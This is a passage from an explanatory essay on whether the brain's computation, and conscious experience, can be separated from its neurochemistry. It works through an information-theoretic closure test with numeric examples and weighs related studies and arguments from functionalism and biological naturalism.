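Energy use gives a better reason to expect that the brain's computation can't be fully separated from its chemistry. The Brains Blog's *The case against medium independence* (2024) argues that a system can save energy only by exploiting the particular properties of its materials. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that evolution won't have produced brains whose methods work equally well in any material, because such methods waste energy. These are good arguments about how brains probably evolved, but they don't show that a wasteful machine with a large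 power supply couldn't have the same experiences.

### Transmitters as part of the code

Philosophers call whatever carries a computation's information its vehicle, such as the beads of an abacus or the voltages in a chip. Most philosophers assume that the brain's vehicles are nerve impulses, and that their rate or exact timing is what matters. A silicon circuit can produce pulses with the same timing, so on this view the brain's computations don't depend on what the brain is made of.

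A 2026 conference abstract, *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, argues that certain transmitters are also vehicles, at least in part. Nobody has shown that they aren't. The abstract compares this with digestion, which by definition involves specific chemical changes to specific substances, so a machine can't digest food without those substances. If some neural processes resemble digestion in this way, one of three things follows:

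- Some of what the brain does when it thinks isn't computation.
- The brain doesn't literally carry out the kinds of computation that current mathematical theories describe.
- Some computations do depend on their material.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson reject the last option. On The Brains Blog, they point out that a task can be done in many ways and still require a particular physical effect. Cars and bicycles work differently, but both have to carry people. Computation is more flexible, because someone can do the same calculation with pencil and paper, with a machine or in their head.

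The disagreement therefore depends on what makes a transmitter a vehicle. If acetylcholine carries information only because its level rises and falls and receptors respond, then another molecule, or a number in a program, could carry the same information. Carbachol already stands in for acetylcholine at its receptors. The abstract's argument would need a case where the molecule's chemical identity affects the computation in a way that no substitute could match. Even that would be a fact about the brain's computation, and would leave open whether experience depends on it.

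### A test for implementation details

Information theory can make the phrase "implementation detail" exact. Let X be a higher-level description of a brain at one moment, such as which neurons are firing. Let X_next be the same kind of description a moment later, and let M be the chemical detail that X leaves out. X is closed with respect to M if:

I(X_next; M | X) = 0

The left side is how many bits of information M adds about X_next once X is known. It equals the uncertainty about X_next when only X is known, minus the uncertainty when both X and M are known. If the result is zero, the chemistry adds nothing to the prediction and is an implementation detail relative to X.

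In a made-up example, a resting neuron repeatedly receives the same input. It fires with a probability of 0.1 when a modulator's level is low and 0.5 when it is high, and the two levels are equally common. If X describes only the resting neuron and its input, the probability of firing given X is 0.3, and the uncertainty about whether it fires is 0.88 bits. If the modulator level is also known, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits when the level is low and 1 bit when it is high, or about 0.73 bits on average. Knowing the level therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.15 bits on average, so X isn't closed.

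Suppose X now includes the modulator level, and M is which of several identical vesicles sits nearest the membrane. If M makes no difference to the chance of firing, it gives no further information about firing once X is known, so X is closed. The remaining uncertainty is still 0.73 bits, so a description can be closed even if what happens next is partly random.

The test becomes harder to pass as M becomes more detailed. If M includes the position of every calcium ion just before a vesicle releases its contents, and this is enough to predict whether the neuron will fire, then M adds all 0.73 bits. Strictly speaking, no description is closed if it leaves out the source of its own noise. A description of a language model that leaves out the seed of its pseudorandom generator isn't closed either, since anyone who knows the seed can predict the next word exactly. But that is a poor reason to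 think the particular seed is an important part of how the model works.

A weaker test is whether the system's past helps to predict its future once X is known. The past doesn't help if M is independent each time, like a coin toss, but it does if M is a modulator that changes slowly. In the example, when X leaves out the modulator and its level rarely changes, the neuron has a 43% chance of firing if it fired last time and a 24% chance if it didn't. X therefore fails this test if it leaves out slow chemical shifts, but it can pass if it leaves out only independent random events. Real vesicle release isn't fully independent, because a synapse that has just released a vesicle has fewer left, so X might have to include the number of vesicles too.

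### What similar measures have found

Nobody seems to have run this test on a whole brain with its chemistry as M. It would require recording a great many neurons and the chemicals around them at the same time. But the drug studies suggest that firing alone isn't closed, since changing a modulator changes how neurons respond to the same input. A computational description of the brain would therefore need to include at least some modulators.

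In 2020 Fernando Rosas and colleagues used a related measure at a larger scale, on recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a monkey as it reached for food. From the recordings, they calculated a summary signal that tracked the monkey's wrist position. This signal carried more information about its own future than the total from the electrodes taken separately. That is evidence for a higher-level pattern that isn't obvious from its parts one at a time, but the parts were electrical recordings, not molecules.

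In 2025, Milinkovic and colleagues, including Seth, published a study that matches the closure test more closely. They simulated five connected brain regions and measured how much data from the individual regions improved predictions of a summary of their activity, compared with using only the summary's past. The regions improved the predictions most when they balanced acting together with acting separately. Many researchers associate that balance with consciousness, so the result fits the idea that a conscious brain's levels are hard to separate. But the model was small, and even its lower level, the individual regions, was far above chemistry.

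Other evidence favours separating the computation from the chemistry. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* argues that patterns of neural activity can differ in their low-level details and still have the same meaning for the neurons that receive them. The brain's computation may be nearly independent of such details in some respects but not in others, and this may change in unusual conditions, such as a fever.

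### Why closure wouldn't settle the question

One of Searle's objections is that what a system computes depends on how an observer chooses to describe it. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that relabelling a voltage doesn't change what it causes. Closure would also help answer the objection, because whether a level's current state predicts its future state is a fact about the system.

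Closure alone doesn't show that experience belongs to a given level of description. A description that gives only the brain's weight is very nearly closed, because the weight hardly changes and so the details of the chemistry add almost nothing to predicting it. For this reason, the information closure theory of consciousness, which Acer Chang and colleagues proposed in 2020, also requires a conscious process to carry information about its surroundings.

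Several levels of the same system can be closed at once. In a computer, you can predict what the logic gates will do next from their current states, and what the program will do next from its current values. So closure doesn't determine which level would have the experience, if any did. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out a similar puzzle in the brain, where some levels of computation are accompanied by experience and others aren't, and nobody knows why.

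Closure can also hide differences in how a system works. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* considers a rule that treats two states as the same if they would produce the same outputs for every possible series of inputs. Under this rule, a network with feedback loops can have exactly the same description as an enormous table of ready-made answers. The paper concludes that a description relevant to consciousness must also include what happens when someone interferes with the system's internal parts.

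The equation is also about predicting X_next, which is a physical state. To show that chemistry is a mere detail for consciousness, a functionalist would need a different result:

I(E; M | X) = 0

Here E is the experience itself, which we can measure only through reports and other behaviour. These follow from the activity that X already describes, so Type A biological naturalists can accept that X is closed and still say that experience depends on M. Finding that X isn't closed wouldn't prove them right either, because a functionalist could add the missing chemistry to X.

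A closed level would still give functionalists a good argument. If M adds nothing to predicting what people do, then any part of experience that depends on M makes no difference to what they say about it, and their descriptions of it would be right only by luck. Block could answer that living people don't need luck, because their chemistry and their computations always occur together. The descriptions would become unreliable only in a being that had the computations without the chemistry.
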